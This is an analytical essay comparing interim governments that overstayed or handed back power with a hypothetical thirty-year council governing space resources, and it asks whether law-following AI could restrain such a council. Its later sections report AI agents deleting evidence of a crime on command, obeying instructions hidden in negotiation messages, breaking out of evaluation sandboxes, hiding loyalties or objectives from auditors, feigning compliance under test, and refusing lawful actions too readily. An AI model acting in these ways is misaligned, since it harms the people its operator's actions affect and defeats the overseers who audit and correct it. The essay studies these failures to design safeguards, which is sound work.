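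The deadlines for giving up interim power are often unrealistic. Forster (2020), in *Interim Governance Arrangements in Post-Conflict and Fragile Settings*, notes that Nepal needed almost six years to reintegrate its former fighters. When nobody could meet a deadline, even honest leaders have a reason to overstay, and dishonest leaders can use it as an excuse. Haiti's Transitional Presidential Council promised elections for November 2025. The electoral authority then called that date impossible, citing insecurity and lack of money, and announced new dates in August and December 2026. Buril reports that the postponements left many people doubting that the vote would happen.

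In Pakistan an unelected caretaker government must hold elections within ninety days of parliament's dissolution. In 2023 the outgoing government approved a new census just before it left, which forced officials to redraw every constituency. The Supreme Court made the president and the election commission agree on a date, and Pakistan voted in February 2024, about six months after the dissolution. The council's deadline could slip in the same way if the treaty required the council to complete a survey or audit before a handover.

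Mali's military government abandoned its deadline. Colonel Assimi Goïta led a coup in 2020, overthrew the civilian interim leaders in 2021 and promised a return to civilian rule. In July 2025 a transitional council full of his allies gave him five more years, renewable "as many times as necessary until the country is pacified". Nobody defined "pacified", so no one could show that the condition had been met. The council of nine could use "until humanity is ready" to extend its term in the same way.

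Broader evidence is thin. Strasheim (2017), in *Interim Governments and the Stability of Peace*, observes that earlier research often relied on case studies without a common theory or comparison, which makes it hard to generalise. *Electoral Reversals*, a study of what happens after coups, reports that most successful coup leaders kept power for themselves before the end of the Cold War, whereas after 1990, 74 per cent of cases led to competitive elections. Coup leaders may not have become more willing to give up power, since many foreign donors had begun to make aid depend on elections. The figure also doesn't show how many leaders left office, because a coup leader can win an election.

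### Barring interim leaders from the next election

Forster describes two ways for interim leaders to stay in power. They can extend the transition, or they can hold the election and win it, helped by the publicity that comes with office. Hamid Karzai led Afghanistan's interim administration from 2001, won the presidency in 2004 and kept it until 2014. An interim leader who runs has a stake in the result of an election they organise, even if they act in good faith.

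The usual remedy is to bar interim leaders from standing for election. The African Union's 2007 charter on democracy says that people who seize power unconstitutionally must not take part in the elections that restore democratic order. Burkina Faso's interim leaders accepted a similar bar after President Compaoré fled. In September 2015, weeks before the election, Compaoré's former presidential guard arrested them. The African Union, West African governments, the United Nations and lenders had tied their support to the transition timetable. Buril reports that their pressure and local resistance reversed the coup. The election went ahead, and the interim president, Michel Kafando, handed over power that December. Foreign involvement then fell sharply, and the army seized power twice in 2022.

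Elsewhere, bans on interim leaders standing for election did not last. Mamadi Doumbouya took power in Guinea in 2021 under a charter that forbade him to stand. Voters approved a new constitution without the ban in September 2025, and he won the presidency that December with about 87 per cent of the vote. In Chad, Mahamat Déby's government organised a national dialogue that extended his transition by two years and declared him eligible to stand. He won the election in May 2024, and the country abolished presidential term limits in October 2025. Brice Oligui Nguema, who led a coup in Gabon in 2023, won its election in 2025 with more than 90 per cent of the vote.

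Forster reports that Andry Rajoelina, Madagascar's interim leader, lowered the minimum age for candidates, which let him stand, and restricted candidates with more than one citizenship, which excluded an opponent. Foreign pressure still kept him out of the 2013 election. He won in 2018 and held office until the army overthrew him in October 2025.

In these cases the ban held only while someone other than the interim leader could block a change to the rules. A treaty could forbid council members to sit on the next council or to take a share in any launch for, say, twenty years, but only the signatories should be able to amend that clause. Such a ban also gives interim leaders another reason never to hold the next election, since they cannot win it.

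### Bangladesh's caretaker governments

Bangladesh wrote the handover of power to a caretaker government into its constitution, used it successfully, abused it, abolished it and brought it back. The idea came from the crisis of December 1990, when protesters forced out the military ruler, Hussain Muhammad Ershad, and the parties asked the chief justice, Shahabuddin Ahmed, to run the country until an election. He agreed on condition that he could return to the Supreme Court afterwards. He held the election in February 1991 and returned to the court later that year.

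Bangladesh's two main parties, the Awami League and the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), did not trust each other to run elections. After the opposition boycotted a vote in February 1996, the BNP government passed the Thirteenth Amendment, which required each outgoing government to hand over to a neutral caretaker, normally the most recently retired chief justice, with up to ten advisers. The caretakers had to agree in writing not to stand in the election, could do little beyond routine business, and had ninety days to hold the vote. The caretakers of 1996 and 2001 met the deadline, and both times the party that had just left office lost.

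Politicians then fought over who would be caretaker. In 2004 the BNP government raised the retirement age for judges, so that a man the Awami League considered a BNP sympathiser would be next in line. After violent protests in 2006 he declined the post, and the president, whom the BNP had chosen, took it himself. The Awami League withdrew from the election. On 11 January 2007 the president, under pressure from the army, declared a state of emergency and cancelled the vote. Fakhruddin Ahmed, a former central bank governor, became head of a new caretaker government.

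The government stayed for almost two years. It jailed the leaders of both parties, Sheikh Hasina and Khaleda Zia, on corruption charges, while the army encouraged rivals to replace them. It argued that a fair vote needed a new electoral roll, and it produced one with photographs, dropping more than ten million false or duplicate names. The argument was sound, but it also gave the government a reason to stay. But the parties held together, students rioted, food prices rose, and the army did not want to lose its well-paid work on United Nations peacekeeping missions. The government held the election in December 2008 and handed power to Hasina about a week later.

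In May 2011 the Supreme Court ruled by a narrow majority that rule by unelected caretakers violated the constitution, though it suggested that caretakers could still run the next two elections. Within weeks, Hasina's elected government used its large majority in parliament to abolish the caretaker system. She won the next three elections while in office. The BNP boycotted two of them and called the other a fraud. She fled in August 2024, after security forces had killed hundreds of protesters and the army had stopped defending her.

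Muhammad Yunus, an economist and Nobel peace laureate, then led an interim government that the constitution no longer provided for. The Supreme Court, asked by the president for an opinion, found the government necessary and later dismissed challenges to it. The army chief promised to back it for eighteen months. The government's commissions proposed far more reforms than it could carry out in that time, and Yunus could have asked to stay until they were finished. Instead, the government put a package of reforms to a referendum on election day in February 2026. Voters approved the package, the BNP won the election, and the new government took over.

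Buril notes that this avoided a longer transition but left the reforms to a party that had objected to some of them. The interim government had also excluded the Awami League from the negotiations, and the League could not contest the election. The handover was on time, but it was a limited success because part of the country had no chance to choose the successor.

The High Court struck down the abolition of the caretaker system in December 2024, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court's appellate judges restored the system for elections after the one in 2026. The BNP would therefore have to hand power to neutral caretakers before the next election, if the system lasts until then. An elected party abolished it in 2011 once it had the votes, and signatories to a stewardship treaty could similarly abandon the treaty once they were strong enough to do without it.

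### What punctual handovers share

In the cases that went well, the holder of power usually had an agreed successor, faced someone able to resist if they stayed too long, and could expect a decent life afterwards. All three conditions were present in Chile. Augusto Pinochet's 1980 constitution required a plebiscite on giving him eight more years. When he lost it in October 1988, the head of the air force acknowledged the defeat to reporters before the government did, and the other military commanders refused to grant Pinochet emergency powers. He handed the presidency to an elected successor in March 1990, remained head of the army for eight more years and then became a senator for life.

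The protection he received made that exit worth taking, but it also delayed justice for his regime's victims. Leaders who expect prison have a strong reason to hold on to power. Other rulers may have noticed that a court in Bangladesh sentenced Hasina to death in her absence in November 2025. A treaty could promise council members pensions and protection from prosecution for honest mistakes. If it also forgave theft to get them out of office, their duties as trustees would mean little.

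The prospect of returning later can also make it easier to give up power. After a coup in Mali in 1991, Amadou Toumani Touré held elections, handed over power in June 1992 and won the presidency as a civilian ten years later. *Electoral Reversals* contrasts Mali's army with the Greek colonels, who seized power in 1967 and gave it up only after a botched intervention in Cyprus brought them close to war with Turkey.

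Good character is an unreliable explanation for why some rulers give back temporary power. General Olusegun Obasanjo handed Nigeria to an elected president on 1 October 1979, the date his predecessor had announced four years earlier. He was elected president himself in 1999, and in 2006 his allies tried to change the constitution to allow him a third term. Obasanjo denied being behind the attempt, and the Senate blocked it.

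The United Nations' administrations of territories may be the closest parallels to a council with an international mandate. In October 1999 the Security Council gave a UN mission full legislative and executive authority over East Timor until January 2001. After two extensions, the mission handed power to an independent government on 20 May 2002. The UN's officials had careers elsewhere, depended on others for money and troops, and had no claim to the country.

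In June 1999 the Security Council had also created a mission to run Kosovo for an initial twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". Any permanent member could therefore veto ending it, and Russia objected to Kosovo's independence. The mission still existed twenty-five years later, although it had lost most of its powers. Its staff had no obvious wish to rule Kosovo for ever, and the wording of its mandate and the permanent members' disagreement are enough to explain its survival. This case supports Jefferson's preference for powers that lapse unless someone renews them.

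### From presidents to a council of nine

Protest, the most effective restraint on presidents, might do little against the council. People notice a president's third term in their taxes, their jobs and the behaviour of the police, but few would risk being shot over who controls a distant galaxy. Protesters also could not reach the interceptors the way protesters in Burkina Faso reached the parliament. Resistance would probably have to come from governments and the council's own staff.

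Council members might also find it easier to leave than presidents do. Unless they had broken the law, they would have no stolen money to protect and no enemies waiting to jail them. A president who stays gets most of the benefits personally, whereas nine members who stayed would have to share them and keep one another's trust. Some differences between the council and a president would make leaving easier and others would make it harder, and nobody has data showing which matter more.

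If each council had the same two-in-nine chance of overstaying as the presidents, the chance that five councils in a row would all leave on time, over 150 years, would be only about 28 per cent. The presidents' rate may be badly wrong for a council, but a reflection that lasts for centuries needs a very small risk of overstaying at each handover.

The record is also biased in ways that are hard to correct. Versteeg and colleagues say theirs was the first study to document failed attempts to evade term limits, so earlier researchers saw mainly the presidents who succeeded. Uneventful handovers get even less attention. Counting the acting mayors, interim headteachers and court-appointed receivers who give up their posts every day would make temporary power look very safe, but they all answer to somebody stronger, and the council might not.

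Holders of temporary power can make lasting changes even if they leave on time. *The Role of Interim Governments* points out that interim rulers can affect the constitution, the economy and the army's place in the new order. A council could leave on the last day of its mandate after choosing the licensing rules, the tracking network and most of the staff its successor would inherit.

### Death as the last term limit

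Many rulers have left power only by dying. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for thirty-six years and carefully prepared his succession, but Spain held free elections within two years of his death in 1975. The longest-serving president on Grothe and Vaughan's list, Teodoro Obiang of Equatorial Guinea, has held office for 47 years, and Cameroon's Paul Biya is 93. Neither can stay in office much longer, even if their constitutions allow it.

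Advanced technology could remove this limit, according to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Digital minds would not age, and AI-driven medicine might slow or stop ageing in people. In the essay's example, Stalin in the 1950s uploads his mind to a computer or trains an AI to imitate his personality closely. He could then live indefinitely and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. According to the essay, such a regime could last for ever without outside interference.

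Copying would prolong a ruler's life and also replace the subordinates who might refuse an order. Forethought adds that rulers who can design the next generation's minds can choose successors who agree with them, and that people who can edit their own preferences could make sure they never change their minds. When a dictator dies of old age, his heirs can at least disagree with him, as King Juan Carlos did with Franco.

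Immortal rulers might not be so secure. Regimes often survive a ruler's death. Faure Gnassingbé inherited power in Togo when his father died in 2005, and Mahamat Déby did the same in Chad in 2021. Rulers also lose office through coups, lost wars and lost elections, none of which depends on old age. An army of Stalins might be unstable too, since each copy would share the original's ambition and suspicion of colleagues. None of the technology exists yet, and Forethought's argument assumes that AI will bring it within decades.

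A longer life might even make some rulers more willing to leave. Ten years out of office is a smaller share of a thousand-year life, and a ruler who expects to live that long could hope to return, as Touré did. But someone with a thousand years ahead would also gain far more from keeping a star system than someone who is already eighty.

Mortality limits how long members of the council of nine could overstay their mandate, even if the treaty doesn't mention it. Members who took their seats at fifty would be eighty when the thirty-year mandate ended, and if they refused to leave, few would still be in charge twenty years later. The term would feel very different to members who did not age, and old age would not remove them if they stayed. Jefferson's nineteen-year period has the same weakness because he derived it from mortality tables, and in a population that didn't die, a period calculated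 that way would never end.

Drafters could replace death as the limit on service with a lifetime maximum of thirty years on the council. The limit would have to cover copies as well, or a member could retire and leave a copy in the seat. An exact copy is easy to define, but an AI trained on a member's speeches and decisions might vote the same way without being a copy. The treaty would have to say how closely such an AI must resemble the member to count as the same person.

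## Can AI systems hold their own operators to the rules?

The temporary rulers who left on time usually faced soldiers, judges or officials who would have resisted if they had stayed. A council of nine that replaced such people with AI systems would not face that resistance unless the systems resisted instead. Several legal scholars and AI researchers think developers could build systems that would. People would still hold office and make decisions, but the systems carrying out their orders would refuse to break the rules. In the more ambitious proposals, the systems would enforce the rules against the office-holders.

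### What a law-following AI refuses

The most detailed proposal comes from O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*. They argue that AI agents, meaning systems that could do anything a human expert does at a computer, should serve their operators loyally but only within the law. Such an agent should refuse illegal orders, and it should also refuse to use illegal means to reach a lawful goal.

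They contrast this with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever that helps its operator and the risk is worth taking. A henchman would still obey most laws most of the time, because fines and scandals hurt its operator. In everyday use, outsiders might not be able to tell the two apart.

The argument for making AI systems refuse to break the rules even for their operators is that AI could replace officials who can be imprisoned or sued. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, but might have nobody to sue if the warden were an AI, because the AI is not a legal person, the medical staff believed the note, and the state may be immune. Since punishment afterwards would not work, the system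 has to refuse beforehand. The argument is stronger for cosmic resources, because no court could undo a launch to another star.

Laws have an advantage over moral values as a guide for AI systems, because legislatures enact them openly and courts have procedures for settling what they mean, whereas no comparable list of moral principles is generally accepted (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). This suits a stewardship treaty well, since its signatories would disagree about ethics but would all have signed the same text.

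The proposal covers only some laws, mainly the core of constitutional and criminal law and basic rules against injuring others, and O'Keefe and colleagues would let an agent take some legal risk. The council's systems would need only a short list of absolute refusals. These might include refusing to launch the council's own probes without a court's permission, to process a licence for a firm in which a council member holds shares, or to take the council's orders after its last day.

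O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on whether governments should avoid the problem by banning AI from such work, but they doubt that a ban would be wise. A ban would give up real benefits, rival states might not follow it, and people may need trusted AI systems to check the ones they do not trust.

### Whose reading of the law

Suppose the thirty years have run out, no successor is ready, and the council orders the interceptors to keep taking its commands. An AI system that followed the treaty's wording would refuse, but one that followed its purpose might conclude that leaving the sky unguarded would defeat the point of the mandate, and obey. Participants in the 2025 Cambridge workshop observed that developers have to choose between text and purpose, and that the systems will then apply that choice automatically on a large scale.

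An AI could rely on its own legal judgment, but it might then act on a conclusion that no human lawyer shares. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the system to predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude factors that could help the operator escape liability without making the act legal, such as the operator's ability to bribe the judge, hide documents or obtain a pardon.

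Many rules that bind governments never reach a court, so there is little basis for predicting how a court would apply them. A stewardship treaty would start with no case law. Its drafters could require AI systems to ask the treaty's court before any irreversible act and, if the court had not answered, to choose the option a successor could most easily undo.

The court would then hold a lot of power, since one ruling could change how every system behaves at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country should hear such disputes first. A treaty could draw its panels from many countries. As with the caretaker rules, the council should not have the final say on its own mandate. The American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the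 government's AI systems to refuse orders based on those interpretations.

Some scholars at the workshop worried about enforcing laws too well. People resent perfect enforcement even of traffic rules they support, and legislators often write rules on the assumption that officials will be lenient. This concern matters less for nine people with a handful of duties than for a whole population. Others thought that placing legal duties on AI might distract attention from its developers. The proposal leaves developers and operators open to lawsuits. It also creates an unusual legal entity, with duties but no rights of its own, which *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls the proposal's central innovation. Several participants thought that a court could not fairly judge whether an AI had broken the law without granting it some rights, such as the right to appeal.

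### Whom a loyal system serves

Developers could also give AI systems the broader duties of a trustee. Benthall and Shekman (2023) describe how in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*. The designer first identifies the setting the system will work in and the people it should serve, then assesses their best interests, combining them where people disagree. After that, the designer builds a system that pursues those interests with loyalty and care.

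The council's designers would struggle to determine the interests at stake, as a guardian in court would, and could fall back on the same narrower aim of keeping choices open. They would also have to be careful about whom the system serves. Benthall and Shekman define a fiduciary AI as one that upholds the duties its operator owes to others, so a system that served the nine members themselves, however faithfully, would not qualify.

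Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the duties on the developer instead. A company that runs an AI assistant decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes, while users cannot see the training data or check that the assistant works in their interest. Lange argues that if the company designs the assistant to encourage users to rely on it, the company owes them loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and that it can breach these duties without harming anyone.

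He is writing about products such as advisers and companions, and his argument may not extend to models that people run on their own machines. But the firm that supplied the council's software would be in a similar position if it could update the interceptors remotely. A treaty could make the firm a fiduciary of all the signatories and require it to announce every change. Any undisclosed update would then be a breach, even if nobody could prove that it contained a trap.

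### An AI that enforces a constitution

A law-following AI system only refuses to break the rules, but *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers a system that also compels others to follow them. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. William MacAskill summarises the argument in the Forethought essay that imagined a government of Stalins. He supposes that one dominant power wants its constitution to last.

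The dominant power first trains an AGI that can interpret the constitution and whose goal is to enforce it. The constitution can be long and subtle, because the AGI can apply it to situations its drafters never imagined. The dominant power then gives the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI might run the country, or every military and police robot might obey the constitution and consult the AGI when its meaning is in doubt. The robots would also watch for anyone building machines loyal to anything else.

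The founders would store copies of the AGI's weights in many places, so that no single fire or bomb could destroy them all. Digital error correction would keep the copies accurate for millions of years or more. But a working system has to learn, and learning might gradually change its goals. The institution would therefore periodically load an original copy, which has learned nothing since the founding, and have it check the systems in use. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the American constitution means.

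For a difficult decision, the institution could load several copies of the original AI, brief each one differently, let them discuss the case and take a majority vote. If nine copies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting a decision wrong, the majority would be wrong about once in 30,000 decisions. Voting would not correct a flaw that all the copies shared from their original training, and Finnveden and his co-authors claim only that it removes effectively random drift.

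They conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. It would need enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution, or from settling uninhabited parts of space outside its control. Preventing such settlement is the council's whole job. An AGI of this kind could therefore guard the stars, with the treaty as its constitution, and enforce it against the nine members as readily as against anyone else.

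A treaty between rivals could work in the same way without a dominant power. In MacAskill's version, two countries each align all their military and police AI with the text of the treaty. Each must be able to verify that the other has done so, because a country that secretly kept an army not aligned with the treaty would win. He expects that future progress in interpretability, the study of what a model's internal numbers represent, could make this verification possible in principle. Such treaties need not be permanent, and both sides might sign them just to avoid war.

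All of this assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend. Finnveden and his co-authors say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. They think it could eventually be easier with AI than with people, because developers can test a system in thousands of simulated crises and perhaps read its reasoning directly. But they warn that if companies keep building more capable systems without solving the problem, AI might permanently displace human control, leaving no human stewards to restrain.

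### Who controls the enforcer

A council with an AI system's weights and enough computers could retrain the system to remove its safeguards. Researchers have repeatedly done this to openly released models with a modest amount of extra training. Shared keys to the weights would make it harder. Each signatory could also keep an original copy of the system and compare its decisions with those of the one in use.

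If a developer planted a hidden loyalty in an AI system before it was copied, comparing the copies would not expose it, because they would all share the loyalty and confirm one another's decisions. The best safeguard is to supervise the training itself, with engineers from opposing governments present throughout. If AI systems did most of the development work, they could also refuse to build a hidden loyalty into their successors, though this works only if the first systems in the chain are honest.

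Andy Hall, a political economist at the Hoover Institution, makes a more basic objection to constitutions that AI companies write for their own models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a revised constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. Hall found the document thoughtful but denied that it was a constitution. "Anthropic writes it, interprets it, enforces it, and can rewrite it tomorrow," he wrote in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall*. Nobody outside the company could stop it from abandoning its stated principles.

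A company could answer that a published text at least gives staff, customers and journalists something to hold it to, and Hall gives Anthropic credit for doing this thinking in public. But his point applies to the council. If the nine members could edit the rules their systems follow, those rules would restrain everyone except them. Separating the powers would help, because the council would then use a system it could not change. The signatories could write the text, independent engineers could train the system, a court could interpret the text, and other governments could hold the computers.

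### A rule that nobody can change

An enforcer that nobody could alter would be safe from the council but, like interceptors with unchangeable software, it would make the treaty's mistakes permanent. In Verfassungsblog's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022), law professor Oren Perez compares ways of binding successors. A mayor who installs speed bumps binds later mayors more firmly than one who lowers the speed limit, because the bumps have to be dug up. Self-executing code can bind them even more firmly. Perez thinks all such devices need a built-in release. This matters most for code, because courts, parliaments and civil disobedience have less power over a program than over an official.

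Keeping an AI's values perfectly stable could defeat the purpose of the reflection. According to Forethought, one way to prevent drift would be to forbid any reasoning that might change the values, which in the extreme would halt progress in philosophy. Forethought hopes that few institutions would go that far. The council's enforcer should therefore protect the resources without restricting the debate.

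The treaty would therefore need an expiry date and an amendment procedure, and the system would have to enforce those clauses as strictly as the rest. Suppose two-thirds of the signatories can amend the text by voting twice, a year apart. An original copy of the system would have no record of amendments made after its training, and might treat a system that followed one as disloyal. It would need a way to confirm the votes, such as digital signatures from the governments concerned. Anyone who stole enough of those governments' signing keys could then rewrite the treaty, so the keys would need as much protection as the system's weights.

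Expiry is harder to build in. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* lasts partly because its goals include keeping its own dominance. An enforcer for the council would instead have to resist if the council tried to switch it off in the twentieth year, but let the signatories switch it off in the thirtieth. Telling these two cases apart takes the same kind of legal judgment as recognising a lawful successor, and a mistake in either direction would be serious.

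### How AI systems treat rules today

Understanding the rules is no longer the main obstacle. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay 2023) used American court opinions to test whether models could apply the standard of fiduciary duty. A model from 2020 was right 27 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, while OpenAI's latest model at the time was right 78 per cent of the time. In law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in 2022, but OpenAI's o3 had earned several A+ grades by 2025.

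Acting on that knowledge is a separate skill. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had seventeen openly released models negotiate refunds, bills and sales on behalf of a simulated client. Each agent had to stay within its authority, keep the client's secrets and never settle for less than the client's limit. The best model reached a correct and faithful outcome in 75 per cent of cases and the worst in 6 per cent. Of the deals the models struck, 48 per cent broke at least one duty. In some cases the other side hid an instruction in its message, which agents obeyed between 5 and 57 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

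Liu ran the models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, so stronger systems might do better. The test was feasible, since a simple program Liu wrote for it succeeded 92 per cent of the time. Liu tried better instructions and an extra layer of protective code on one model, and neither helped much.

An AI may break a rule written into its instructions. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants for companies and found that compliance under identical conditions differed by 46 percentage points from one model to another. Some models treated a regulation as binding however the researchers worded it, while others broke it more readily when the penalty was low or when the rule did not read like a command. Neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained the models predicted which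 ones would comply, so signatories would have to test the exact model the council used.

People seem to follow instructions to respect copyright better than AI agents do. In *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), agents and humans infringed copyright about equally often when nobody mentioned it. When the researchers told both groups to respect intellectual property, the agents chose copyrighted material substantially more often than the humans did.

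*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) comes closest to the council's situation. Rivasseau had sixteen models monitor staff messages at a fictional bank, with instructions to obey the chief executive and protect profits. In the messages, an employee finds evidence of fraud, confronts the chief executive and then writes that he is bleeding in the basement. The chief executive tells the AI that someone has dealt with the employee "permanently" and orders it to delete his messages.

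Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each model. The models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs, often after reasoning openly that it was evidence of a crime. Four models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, never did. This shows that developers can produce models that refuse a direct illegal order, at least in a test that a model might recognise as one. But ten refusals are weak evidence of reliability, because a model that obeyed a quarter of the time would still refuse all ten times in about one case in eighteen. A council could also rephrase an order and try again. If a system wrongly obeyed one order in a thousand, and each attempt were independent, a council that tried a thousand times would have a 63 per cent chance of being obeyed at least once.

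Real incidents in 2026 also showed that the companies building the most advanced AI systems cannot yet keep them within the limits they set. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation that should have kept them isolated. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Neither company had asked for these break-ins. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a problem for using AI to check its operators, because such a system must disobey them only when the law requires it.

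An AI system that behaves perfectly might only be pretending to accept the rules, because one willing to break them for its operator would still pass any test it recognised. *Superintelligence and Law (2026)* doubts that anyone can yet make an AI treat the law as a duty, and notes that AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a measure without achieving its purpose.

### The council's temptations, with AI in the way

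A law-following system would handle the member with shares in a launch company fairly well if it could see the shareholding. It could compare every application with the members' declared interests and refuse to process a conflicted one. It could also refuse to delay a competitor without a recorded reason. But a system that refuses to break the rules may not report the problem. Of the 55 runs in which Rivasseau's models did not delete evidence, only 16 included an attempt to get help for the employee. A treaty would therefore have to specify whom the system should alert and ensure that the alert reaches someone outside the council. The system would still miss favours that members agreed in private.

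When the council proposes to send its own probes "to protect" the resources, the system must check the facts as well as the law. The medical staff in the prison example followed the rules but still did harm because they trusted a forged note. Similarly, an interceptor system that received only the council's tracking data could obey the treaty while acting on an invented emergency. It should therefore also receive data from sensors that other governments run, and refuse an irreversible launch when the sources disagree.

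AI systems that refuse too readily would also be dangerous. Workshop participants discussed autonomous weapons that wrongly decline to fire on a lawful target, endangering the people who rely on them. If the council's systems hesitated to stop a real rival's probe, the probe might take a star system permanently. As with shared keys, a treaty could set a lower bar for stopping an uncrewed craft near Earth than for launching one.

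The system would be most useful at the end of the thirty years. If the interceptors, licensing office and communications all stopped taking the old council's orders on the same day, its nine members would lose their power. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments could also use AI agents that refuse to deal with any agent not certified as law-following, which would isolate a council that had swapped in its own systems. But the members would know the date in advance, and a council that planned to stay would try to retrain or replace its systems well before then. Outsiders would therefore need to watch most closely in the earlier years, when nothing seemed wrong.

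### What outsiders would have to check

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider it essential to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when instructed not to, before giving them government power. For the council, signatories could already do part of this by testing the system on thousands of simulated illegal orders, publishing the results and rejecting any model that failed. Such testing would have ruled out most of the models in Rivasseau's test, but it covers only situations that the testers think of.

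Nobody can yet rule out that an AI system has a hidden loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits (2026)* concerns loyalties that stay dormant until a particular condition arises, which auditors can miss if they can only question the model. Closer access helps. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, four teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found it, while the team that could only question it did not. However, that model did have a hidden objective, and no method can show that a model has none. A developer who feared an audit would also work harder to conceal one.

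Outsiders would then have to confirm that the interceptors run the same system they had tested. They can do this by checking a digital fingerprint of the weights on a computer they trust. A fingerprint from the council's own machines would be harder to trust, given the gaps Ansari found in chip security. A system that keeps learning while in use would no longer match its fingerprint after a day, so signatories would have to freeze it between inspections or retest it at each one.

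They would also need to know that the council had no other AI. A law-following interceptor fleet offers little protection if an unrestricted system elsewhere is designing a second fleet. Inspectors could probably find the largest data centres, but a smaller one might be enough to run a system that had already been trained. Two rival countries trying to verify a treaty would face this problem across their whole economies and would probably refuse to open their military systems to each other. MacAskill claims only that methods for verifying such a treaty might exist in the future.

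Governments that set up a council before these checks were possible could still use AI systems trained to refuse unlawful orders, but they would be unwise to let them replace every human guard. Launching an interceptor could require approval from both a human crew and the AI system. A council that wanted to stay past its term would then have to corrupt the software and win over the crew, and software with a hidden loyalty could not launch an interceptor by itself. The drawback is that either the crew or the system could also block a lawful interception.
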